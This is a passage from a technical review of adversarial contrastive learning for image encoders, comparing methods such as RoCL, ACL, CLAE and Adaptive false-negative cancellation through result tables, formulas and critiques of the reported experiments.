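| None (random weights) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, Adversarial-to-Adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, Adversarial-to-Standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, Dual Stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Most of the robustness came from the labelled stage, which reached 49.36% robust accuracy from random weights. Pre-training with Dual Stream added about 3.5 points, nearly all from the attacked views, since ordinary SimCLR added only 0.6. Attacking both views without keeping a clean pair gave lower clean accuracy than no pre-training. Dual Stream helped more on CIFAR-100, where it raised clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%. On CIFAR-10 with a much wider network, it added only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy.

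Pre-training also shortened training on labelled data. The pre-trained network reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one pass through the labelled data, while the network with random initial weights took 74 more passes to reach the same accuracy.

Fine-tuning RoCL gave less consistent results. On ResNet-18, following RoCL with supervised adversarial training produced 80.26% clean and 40.77% robust accuracy, both lower than supervised adversarial training alone. On ResNet-50, the same combination raised robust accuracy by almost four points. With a contrastive loss added during fine-tuning, ResNet-18 reached 91.34% clean and 49.66% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy warrants caution, because ResNet-50 reached only 84.67% with the same recipe, while every other method tested on both networks had higher clean accuracy on the larger one. A reviewer pointed out that RoCL followed by fine-tuning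 did not always beat training from scratch.

The most striking result for ACL came from training with very few labels. Jiang and colleagues kept labels for 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, and proceeded in three stages:

1. Pre-train with ACL on all the images, without labels.
2. Fine-tune that network on the 500 labelled images in the ordinary way, and let it guess a label for every other image.
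3. Start again from the pre-trained weights and run adversarial training on the whole set, using true labels where they exist and guessed labels elsewhere.

With 1% of the labels, the final network scored 75.66% on clean images and 50.67% on attacked ones. Using 10% of the labels raised these scores only slightly, to 76.66% and 51.09%. UAT++, which also trains on guessed labels but has no pre-training stage, scored 70.79% and 50.43% with 10% of the labels, but 41.88% and 30.46% with 1%. Pre-training with Selfie, an older self-supervised task, gave 53.54% and 37.75% with 1% of the labels.

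The guessed labels account for much of the difference. After ACL pre-training, 86.73% of them were correct across the training set, compared with 46.75% after Selfie and 37.67% with no pre-training. But contrastive learning makes good use of few labels even without attacks, and Jiang and colleagues did not report the 1% result for plain SimCLR, which would show how much the attacked views contribute. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published all three papers, called the result "amazing" but added "if reliable?" in brackets. The reviewer asked for more comparison methods, more network types and a test at the scale of ImageNet.

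### Attacked images as training material for clean accuracy

Ho and Vasconcelos measured success by clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 8/255, adding CLAE to SimCLR raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 83.27% to 83.32%, a change well within the reported variation between runs. A budget of 0.07 helped less than 0.03 in all these tests, and on CIFAR-10 it left accuracy slightly below plain SimCLR's.

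The gains were larger without a linear layer. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a classifier that labels each image by a vote of its 200 nearest neighbours rose from 34.94% to 38.89%. CLAE also reduced the need for large batches. With a batch of 64, it reached 54% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than plain SimCLR with a batch of 256.

Ho and Vasconcelos then pre-trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the encoder on eight other datasets. CLAE beat SimCLR on seven and tied on the eighth, a set of pet photographs. Most of the gains were about one percentage point, such as from 50.6% to 51.5% on textures. These small but consistent gains support the claim that training on attacked images can improve a representation as well as protect it against attacks.

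RoCL and ACL appear to contradict this, because the robust versions of both encoders lost clean accuracy under a linear probe. But the methods differ in relevant ways. CLAE attacks with one FGSM step and keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics, using the clean ones for clean images. ACL's encoder also kept 91.02% clean accuracy when Jiang and colleagues used its clean statistics. For CLAE, training with PGD, a stronger attack, helped slightly less than training with FGSM on CIFAR-100.

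The whole-batch attack was surprisingly weak. Ho and Vasconcelos report that it lowered a downstream classifier's accuracy by only 20%, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a fraction of the original accuracy. Attacks that use labels usually do far more damage. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute the difference to the fact that their attack's direction changes with every batch, whereas the weights of a classifier trained on labels stay roughly the same.

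The attack's design probably contributes too. CLAE starts from an exact copy of the clean view, where only the negatives determine the attack's direction, and takes a single step. The 40-step contrastive attack by Ghofrani and colleagues did far more damage to a different encoder, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how fragile contrastive encoders are.

### Training with other attack losses

Kim and colleagues also asked whether the contrastive loss is the right one for generating the perturbations. They trained four versions of RoCL, each with a different loss in the attack, and tested all four with labelled PGD:

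| Loss raised by the attack during training | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (NT-Xent) | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

Squared error measures how far the attacked vector lies from the positive's vector by summing squared differences, and Manhattan distance does so by summing absolute differences. In the cosine version, the attack changes the angle between the two vectors. None of these three losses uses negatives.

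Each row of the table gives a different encoder's robust accuracy against the same kind of labelled attack, so the table doesn't rank the attacks used in training. The 9.30% for cosine similarity means that training on cosine attacks gave a poor defence, but it doesn't measure how strong a cosine attack is against a given encoder. Comparing the attacks would require running all four against the same encoder.

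Kim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective. But at 8/255 it beats squared error by only 0.15 points, whereas changing the weight of RoCL's minor second term moved robust accuracy by three points. Squared error also preserved almost five more points of clean accuracy. On these figures, an attack without negatives trained about as good an encoder as the full contrastive attack, except at 16/255, where the contrastive version led by 1.7 points. The results in the table aren't enough to explain why the other two losses did poorly.

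### The transfer test

A reviewer asked Kim and colleagues to include RoCL as a source of perturbations in their transfer test. The results for two robust classifiers trained with labels are below, with each classifier's accuracy under direct PGD added for comparison.

| Source of the perturbation | Supervised adversarial training, 8/255 | Same, 16/255 | TRADES, 8/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
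| The classifier itself (direct PGD) | 44.50% | 14.47% | 48.01% | 22.55% |
| The other labelled classifier | 77.48% | 63.87% | 60.73% | 41.87% |
| RoCL with a linear layer, labelled PGD | 69.83% | 48.99% | 64.81% | 48.07% |
| RoCL with its projection head, instance-wise attack | 47.25% | 47.42% | 46.22% | 45.73% |

At 8/255 the instance-wise attack looks far stronger than the other transferred attacks, but doubling the budget to 16/255 barely changed its effect. The larger budget lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a further 14 to 21 points under the other transferred attacks, while under the instance-wise attack one accuracy rose by 0.17 points and the other fell by 0.49.

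The TRADES result at 8/255 is also odd because perturbations from RoCL reduced accuracy further (to 46.22%) than direct PGD did (to 48.01%), even though PGD used the labels and the classifier's own gradients. A perturbation computed on a different network should rarely beat a direct attack with the same budget, so something other than the perturbation may have caused many of the errors.

Augmented test images could explain both this result and the flat one. Kim and colleagues' augmentations can crop an image to as little as 8% of its area, shift its colours, or turn it grey, and the perturbation budget does not limit these changes. If labelled PGD started from ordinary test images, augmentation would affect only the instance-wise row, which matches the table.

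Augmentation does not fully explain the flat row. Many augmented images would still be classified correctly, and doubling the budget of a harmful perturbation should cause more of them to be misclassified. Either the instance-wise perturbation transfers so poorly that it adds few errors at any budget, or the budget didn't change between the two runs. Repeating the same attack on 10,000 test images with new random crops could easily produce differences of up to half a point.

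Measuring the two classifiers' accuracy on augmented images that nobody has attacked would go a long way toward settling the matter. If it were about 47%, the instance-wise attack would have added nothing. Kim and colleagues report neither that accuracy nor whether they augmented the images for this test. Reviewers had asked about the number of attack steps and the augmentations, and the appendix now gives both for training, but it doesn't describe the transfer attack's settings. Until someone runs the control, the row is not good evidence that contrastive perturbations transfer unusually well. The labelled attack on RoCL is safer evidence of some transfer, because its effect grows with the budget.

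The reviewer who asked for the test also questioned Kim and colleagues' claim that RoCL's resistance to perturbations from networks trained with labels was an advantage. If RoCL's perturbations also failed against those networks, the reviewer argued, this resistance would show only that the two kinds of training learn different features.

### Later tests with AutoAttack

The robust accuracies in these 2020 papers come mostly from PGD. Kim and colleagues found that lengthening the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered RoCL's robust accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%. But a longer attack with the same loss and a fixed step size can fail in the same way as a shorter one, a problem that AutoAttack addresses.

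*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) reports results for RoCL under both kinds of test:

| Dataset and classifier on top of RoCL | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 32.47% | 24.11% |
| CIFAR-10, linear layer trained on attacked images | 42.58% | 31.81% |
| CIFAR-10, all weights fine-tuned on attacked images | 50.33% | 46.69% |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 14.93% | 7.58% |
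| CIFAR-100, linear layer trained on attacked images | 22.59% | 11.93% |
| CIFAR-100, all weights fine-tuned on attacked images | 27.95% | 22.70% |

The PGD accuracy of the CIFAR-10 linear probe is almost eight points below the 2020 figure. The longer attack alone is unlikely to explain this, because extra steps made little difference in 2020, so the encoder or other attack settings probably differed. Comparing PGD with AutoAttack within each row is more reliable. AutoAttack lowered the two frozen-encoder results on CIFAR-10 by 8 and 11 points, but the fully fine-tuned result by fewer than 4. PGD had therefore overstated robustness most for the frozen encoder, where the results depended most on label-free training. For a rough comparison, the supervised CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points under AutoAttack.

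Another of RoCL's 2020 results now looks doubtful. Kim and colleagues reported 77.35% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares class scores directly instead of using the usual classification loss. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* reports only 33.33% accuracy for RoCL after 200 steps of an attack of this type. The 2020 attack must have been much weaker or had a tighter perturbation limit.

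Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, argued that the 2020 methods relied heavily on the labelled stage. To show their best robustness, ACL needed adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, and RoCL needed a linear layer trained on attacked images. With an ordinary linear probe and AutoAttack at 8/255, their own method, AdvCL, beat earlier self-supervised methods by 3.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.45 on CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues attribute the weakness of the earlier encoders to a mismatch between tasks. Adversarial contrastive training protects the network's ability to tell one photograph from another, but a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, and an encoder under attack can keep the first ability while losing the second.

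## Why contrastive encoders break under small perturbations

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trace the fragility of ordinary contrastive encoders to the same mismatch between telling photographs apart and telling classes apart. Their explanation has three steps:

1. False negatives spread out a class, so that photographs of dogs end up all over the space of representations.
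2. Spread-out classes lie close to one another.
3. Classes that lie close together are easy to confuse, because a small change to the pixels can carry an image from one class's region into another's.

Supervised networks are fragile too. When Gupta and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% for both an ordinary supervised network and an ordinary contrastive encoder. The explanation therefore concerns budgets of about 1/255 and below, where both kinds still classify some images correctly.

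### Alignment and uniformity

The idea that the loss spreads images out comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They describe representations by two properties. Alignment means that two views of one image have nearly the same vector. Uniformity means that the vectors of all images cover the sphere evenly. Each property has a score, and lower is better for both:

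$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\,\|u - v_+\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{uniformity} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|u - v\|^2}$$

Here $u$ and $v_+$ are the vectors of two views of the same image, $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two independently drawn images, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. The exponential is near 1 for vectors that are close together and near 0 for vectors that are far apart, so crowding raises the uniformity score, and only a perfectly even spread minimises it.

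Wang and Isola proved that NT-Xent splits into these two properties as the number of negatives $M$ grows:

$$\ell - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u \cdot v_+\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{v}\, e^{u\cdot v/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is lowest when alignment is perfect, and the second when uniformity is perfect, provided some encoder can achieve perfect uniformity. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so quadrupling the number of negatives roughly halves it.

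A small experiment by Wang and Isola supports the theorem. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to place each image on a circle. The images covered the circle more evenly after training with the contrastive loss and 256 negatives than after training with labels. However, a network can't achieve both perfect alignment and perfectly even coverage on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment puts all views of a photograph at a single point, and a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly.

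### From false negatives to easily confused classes

In the theorem, negatives are drawn from all the data, including the anchor's own class. An even spread of all images does not determine where each class lies, so the theorem does not establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that false negatives spread each class out. Dogs could be scattered across the whole sphere, or they could fill one region while cats fill the next. The theorem also covers every possible function, whereas a real network tends to give similar images similar vectors. If it didn't, a linear probe on SimCLR could not classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

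Another limitation is that the theorem concerns the projection head's output, not the encoder's representation. In a standard ResNet, every entry of that representation is zero or positive, so the vectors occupy only a small part of the sphere.

A smaller problem is that Gupta and colleagues restate the theorem with the logarithm inside the inner average, where it cancels the exponential and leaves only the average similarity between two images. Wang and Isola point out that any arrangement whose vectors average to zero minimises this quantity, so a few tight clusters on opposite sides of the sphere could minimise it. Wang and Isola's version of the theorem does not have this flaw.

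Direct measurements give the first step better support. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, tracked distances between images of the same class while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The distances grew under MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and shrank under both methods that used labels.

For the second step, Gupta and colleagues compare surface areas. Let $A$ be the area of the sphere, $C$ the number of classes and $N$ the number of images. They take the distance from the centre of a class to its boundary to be proportional to $A/C$, and the distance between images of one class to be at least $A/N$ under contrastive training. The ratio of the first distance to the second is $N/C$. With labels, images of one class can move arbitrarily close together, so the ratio has no upper limit and must be larger than under contrastive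 training.

On CIFAR-10, $N/C$ is 5,000, but Gupta and colleagues found that the average distance between classes was 1.19 times the average distance within a class. The argument goes wrong because it uses areas as distances, and because $A/N$ describes the gap between neighbouring images, which is far smaller than the average distance within a class.

A more careful calculation reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that 128-dimensional vectors cover the sphere perfectly evenly and that each of ten classes fills a compact cap with a tenth of the area. In 128 dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles, so each cap reaches about 83 degrees from its centre. Two images in the same cap have an average cosine of only about 0.02, and the ratio is about 1.01. Perfect uniformity would give a ratio close to 1 even if the classes did not overlap. The measured ratio of 1.19 is low, as Gupta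 and colleagues expected, but it is high enough to show that the real encoder is some way from uniform.

The third step has the least behind it. Gupta and colleagues reason that an attack has to push an image across a decision boundary, so images farther from the boundary need larger perturbations. This leaves out how far the representation moves. If $m$ is the distance from an image's representation to the boundary and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves the representation by about $L\epsilon$ toward it, the attack needs a budget of about

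$$\epsilon \approx \frac{m}{L}$$

Doubling every number in the representation doubles both $m$ and $L$, so the encoder remains equally fragile. The ratio of distances is unaffected by this scaling, but it does not measure $L$. Training that pulls classes apart could make the network steeper between them, so that small pixel changes move the representation farther. Experiments are needed to determine whether wider separation helps in practice.

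### Controlled tests on CIFAR

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks using classification with the cross-entropy loss, self-supervised contrastive learning, and supervised contrastive learning. The last method also has a contrastive loss, but it uses labels to treat every image of the anchor's class as a positive, so it has no false negatives. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data with nearly the same augmentations and averaged the results over five runs.

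| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation. The supervised contrastive network had a distance ratio of 1.98, against 1.19 for the self-supervised one, and was 10.6 points more accurate under attack. But these are only two networks, and using labels both removed false negatives and pulled images of the same class together. The second effect might protect the network by itself.

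CIFAR-100 offers a rough check on whether false negatives cause the fragility, because only about one in a hundred of its negatives is false, a tenth of the rate in CIFAR-10. If false negatives are the cause, the gap should be smaller on CIFAR-100. The gap relative to supervised contrastive learning is smaller, at 3.2 points, but the gap relative to cross-entropy is 4.9 points on both datasets. Supervised contrastive learning, which should produce the most compact classes, was also less robust than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

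Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain why the self-supervised networks are fragile. Gupta and colleagues tested video classifiers on UCF101, a dataset of human action clips. A network trained with the contrastive method TCLR classified 75.5% of clean clips correctly, compared with 59.4% for a supervised network. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the TCLR network's accuracy fell to 4.0% and the supervised network's to 12.6%.

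### Encoders that use no negatives

If false negatives cause this weakness, self-supervised methods without negatives should be more robust. Gupta and colleagues tested several kinds of published ImageNet encoders. BYOL and DINO use no negatives and train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV also has no negatives, but it assigns images to clusters of roughly equal size, which spreads images out as negatives do. MoCo v3 is contrastive, like SimCLR. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

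| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.71% | 16.16% | 0.65% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 68.95% | 4.41% | 0.24% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.34% | 10.81% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.56% | 17.34% | 1.89% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 81.07% | 46.99% | 27.53% |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 76.66% | 27.88% | 2.42% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 77.99% | 51.46% | 14.14% |

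SimCLR and MoCo v3 did much worse than the supervised networks, as the explanation requires, and BYOL did slightly better. SwAV has no false negatives, so its weakness fits the explanation only if uniformity is the cause, however it arises. DINO did better than the supervised transformer at the smaller perturbation budget but much worse at the larger one, so having no negatives did not protect it in general.

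An 8-bit image file cannot store perturbations as small as 0.25/255. At 1/255, which it can store, every ResNet-50 was below 2%. The difference between the ResNet-50 encoders is real, but it would matter little to an attacker.

Different teams also trained these encoders with different augmentations and training lengths, so the rows differ in more than the use of negatives.

### Removing likely false negatives

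A better test is to change only the negatives. Without labels, Gupta and colleagues have to guess which negatives are false from their similarity to the anchor, since a negative whose representation is very close to the anchor's probably shows the same kind of object. Similarity is unreliable early in training, when two photographs might have similar representations because both have a lot of grass in them.

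Adaptive false negative cancellation (Adaptive FNC) starts by removing only negatives with a similarity above 0.99, and lowers this threshold to 0.7 as the representations improve. The published formula counts the selected images as extra positives, but according to the text, the method avoids this because early mistakes would pull unrelated images together.

Gupta and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with FNC and IFND, two older methods designed to improve clean accuracy. FNC uses a fixed threshold and selects a set number of the most similar negatives. IFND clusters images and treats the clusters as stand-in labels.

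| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7% | 13.7% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1% | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| SimCLR with Adaptive FNC, threshold fixed at 0.9 | 93.1% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| SimCLR with Adaptive FNC, threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5% | 19.3% | 8.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

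Without labels or adversarial training, Adaptive FNC closed just over half of the gap in robust accuracy to supervised contrastive learning at 1/255. It reached 19.3%, slightly above the cross-entropy network's 18.6%. This is the best evidence for the false-negative explanation, since the encoder became more robust when little besides the choice of negatives changed. The older methods complicate this explanation because their robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, even though they gained more clean accuracy, which suggests that they also found many false negatives.

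Adding Adaptive FNC to adversarial contrastive training helped less. At 8/255, RoCL's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL's from 39.8% to 41.3%. Gupta and colleagues report an average gain of about 5%, measured relative to the earlier accuracy. Clean accuracy also rose by nearly two points for both methods, so part of the gain may come from a better encoder. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) argues that false negatives can also misdirect the attack toward the image's own class during training. Removing them might help for that reason rather than by making classes more compact.

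*Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) introduces GLOFND, which filters out false negatives using a separate threshold for each anchor, learned from the anchor's similarity to the whole dataset instead of the current batch. The benefit of filtering depends on how common false negatives are in the training data, so a gain on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to ImageNet, where they are much rarer.

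### Spread-out classes and ordinary corruptions

Some results before 2022 suggested that self-supervision makes networks more robust. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) reported benefits against adversarial examples, among other problems. Gupta and colleagues present their findings as evidence that contrastive methods do not make networks more robust. Both results can be true, because Hendrycks and colleagues added a self-supervised task to training with labels.

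Zhong and colleagues also found contrastive encoders more robust than supervised ones, but to distortions applied identically across a whole dataset. They changed the brightness curve of images or shuffled patches and pixels. On five datasets, two supervised ResNet-50 encoders lost an average of 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while nine self-supervised encoders, some trained with negatives and some without, lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. Zhong and colleagues distinguish these distortions from adversarial attacks because they are not chosen to do the most harm to a particular image.

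The results of Zhong and colleagues suggest that spreading out a class also has benefits. When they added a small term to supervised training that rewards uniformity, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled patches rose from 39.70% to 44.34%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Rewarding lower uniformity instead reduced accuracy on the shuffled images to 37.88%. The property that Gupta and colleagues blame for adversarial fragility therefore made a supervised network more robust to shuffled patches.

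Running AutoAttack on these three supervised networks would be a good test of the explanation, because they differ in uniformity but not in labels, architecture or the presence of false negatives. If the more uniform networks were also more fragile, uniformity would be a likely cause.

Whether contrastive encoders are more or less robust than supervised ones to natural corruptions depends on the type of corruption. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, Gupta and colleagues found that SimCLR's loss of accuracy at the mildest level was on average 33% larger than the supervised network's, while BYOL's was about the same. SimCLR did well on changes in brightness and contrast, which are part of its augmentations.

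### A wider comparison in 2025

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested a wider range of encoders and say their results contradict those of Gupta and colleagues. They evaluated seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and a supervised one against 18 attacks that compute a perturbation for each image and 16 that apply a single universal perturbation to all images. Two of the encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, are trained without negatives, using a loss that discourages the entries of a representation from duplicating one another.

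| ResNet-50 encoder | Negatives | FGSM, 0.25/255 | Average of 18 per-image attacks | Average of 16 universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | – | 38.83% | 31.39% | 37.99% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 24.29% | 26.63% | 38.25% |
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 42.67% | 34.04% | 47.82% |
| BYOL | No | 39.41% | 32.86% | 45.79% |
| DINO | No | 24.68% | 27.28% | 41.88% |
| SwAV | No | 24.71% | 27.87% | 37.83% |
| Barlow Twins | No | 42.41% | 33.14% | 40.24% |
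| VICReg | No | 42.42% | 33.12% | 41.30% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. But in their own results for per-image attacks, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV all did worse than the supervised network. Their averages also include very weak attacks, such as a single-pixel change that left the supervised network at 73.27% accuracy.

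Their PGD results also look unreliable. SimCLR kept 26.79% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, more than after one step of FGSM at the same budget, but an iterative attack should not be weaker than a single step. Gupta and colleagues' 40-step PGD reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.89%. The FGSM results are therefore safer for comparing encoders, and the two teams' FGSM figures agree closely for every ResNet-50 that both tested.

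In that column, training with negatives doesn't distinguish robust encoders from fragile ones. The two contrastive encoders have the lowest and highest values, 24.29% and 42.67%, and the encoders without negatives cover almost the same range. MoCo v3 beat DINO by 18 points on ResNet-50, but DINO led by 58.36% to 46.69% on ViT-B/16, the architecture Gupta and colleagues used to compare the two methods. Comparing them on either architecture alone would give the wrong impression of what negatives do.

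Differences between the three versions of MoCo also point to causes other than negatives, which all three use. Averaged over all attacks, MoCo v1 lost 71% of its accuracy, MoCo v2 52% and MoCo v3 46%, compared with 55% for the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the nonlinear projection head introduced in v2 and the prediction head added in v3. But augmentations and batch size also changed between the published encoders they used, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, losses vary more among the MoCo versions than between the supervised network and SimCLR, which lost 53%.

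Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 for all eight encoders and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. This is stronger evidence against the third step than the CIFAR-10 result of Gupta and colleagues is for it, since that result compares distance ratios for only two networks. But the eight encoders differ in many ways, which could hide a modest effect.

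Part of the fragility may come from the linear layer on top. For each encoder, Çağatan and colleagues measured the ratio of how far an FGSM attack turned the class scores to how far it turned the representation. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. Across the encoders, the ratio was strongly related to the loss of accuracy. Two encoders whose representations move by similar amounts under attack can therefore differ in robustness, because the linear layer on one of them depends on directions that the attack can easily change.

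Fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the encoders by accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10. With a linear probe, the supervised encoder had the highest accuracy, 42.8%, and SwAV the lowest, 19.4%. When all the weights were fine-tuned, SwAV had the highest, 79.9%, and the supervised encoder the lowest, 62.3%. A single FGSM step at 0.25/255 is a weak test, but the reversal is large enough that results for frozen encoders may not hold for systems that fine-tune them.

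The evidence on adversarial attacks against the DINO family is mixed. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that DINO's training protects classifiers no better than training with labels, which agrees with the ResNet-50 results but only partly with those for transformers. Newer versions handle natural changes much better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests DINOv2 on changes such as JPEG compression. Neither kind of test searches for the most harmful perturbation, so good results on them are weak evidence that these encoders would withstand an attack.

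## Which way the attack should push the representation

Pushing the representation of a cat photograph toward a negative that shows another cat raises the NT-Xent loss but does not necessarily change the label a classifier gives the photograph. The nearest negatives influence the attack's direction most and are also the most likely to be false negatives, meaning images of the same class. Adversarial contrastive training therefore trains the model partly against changes that would not have caused a classification error.

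Researchers proposed four remedies in 2022 and 2023. Unless stated otherwise, the CIFAR results below use a ResNet-18, a linear probe on the frozen encoder, and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Clusters as stand-in labels

Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, guess which images belong to the same class. Their method, SwARo, works as follows:

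1. Group the encoder's representations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treat each image's cluster as its label.
2. Shuffle the second views in the batch, so that each anchor gets a random partner.
3. If the partner is in a different cluster, change the anchor's pixels to bring it closer to the partner. If it is in the same cluster, push the anchor away from it.
4. Put the pairs back in their original order and train the network to match each attacked anchor with its own second view.

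One step of the attack is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(x+\delta,\, x_\sigma))\big)$$

where $x_\sigma$ is the partner, which takes the positive's place in NT-Xent, and $\beta$ is 1 for a shared cluster and −1 otherwise. With $\beta=-1$ the attack lowers the loss. By the gradient formula for NT-Xent, this moves the anchor along $\sum_k p_k(v_\sigma - v_k)$, toward the partner and away from the other images in the batch. Clusters mean little early in training, so Wahed and colleagues use the ordinary instance-wise attack for the first 100 passes through the data.

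SwARo reached 87.38% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 37.33% under PGD, against 80.91% and 41.39% for ACL. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point, SwARo did better than ACL, with 45.78% against 42.35%. Two such similar attacks should give similar results, so the eight-point gap between SwARo's PGD and BIM scores suggests that the attacks used different settings. It is hard to tell from these figures which encoder is more robust.

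Wahed and colleagues ran a more informative experiment within SwARo, varying the share of batches that used the cluster-based attack and using RoCL's attack on the rest. Raising the share from 10% to 90% increased clean accuracy from 84.11% to 89.13% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 39.58% to 35.95%. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.25, accuracy fell from 73.80% to 42.02%. Aiming at another cluster thus made training less demanding, probably because the partner is random and may lie too far from the anchor for a small perturbation to reach, whereas the contrastive attack favours the nearest images.

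### Weaker positives and harder negatives

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, by Yu, Lou and colleagues, concerns what the network learns from an attacked view. Suppose the attack has moved a cat's representation close to a dog's. Training then pulls the clean cat toward its attacked copy and pushes it away from the dog, although the attacked copy and the dog have almost the same representation. Yu and colleagues call this conflict identity confusion. They keep the attack unchanged and modify the training loss in two ways.

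One change treats the attacked view as a weaker positive. Ordinarily, raising the similarity of two views moves both of them. Yu and colleagues split the similarity between a clean vector $u$ and an attacked vector $a$ into

$$\mathrm{sim}_c(u,a) = c\,\big(u\cdot[a]\big) + (1-c)\,\big([u]\cdot a\big)$$

where square brackets mean that training holds the vector fixed. The value is the ordinary cosine similarity whatever $c$ is, and only the gradient changes. At $c=0.5$ both vectors move equally. A smaller $c$ makes the attacked view do more of the moving, so the clean cat stays away from the dog. At the other extreme, with $c=1$, only the clean views moved toward the attacked ones, and the network collapsed all images to a single point. Performance also began to drop below 0.2, so the clean views need to move a little.

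In a simplified model, a small fixed $c$ raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% and left accuracy under PGD at about 50.2%. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that raised $c$ toward 0.5 as the distance between clean and attacked vectors shrank. It reached 79.46% clean accuracy and 51.37% robust accuracy.

The other change makes the attacked view a harder negative for the images it has come to resemble. Yu and colleagues weight each negative by $w_k = e^{s_k/\tau}$, so the attacked cat next to the dog counts heavily and training pushes the two apart. On its own, this weighting would also push apart cats that rightly resemble one another. They therefore subtract an estimate of the false negatives' contribution, and the sum over negatives in NT-Xent becomes

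$$\frac{1}{1-\pi}\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\, e^{s_k/\tau} - \frac{N}{M}\,\pi \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

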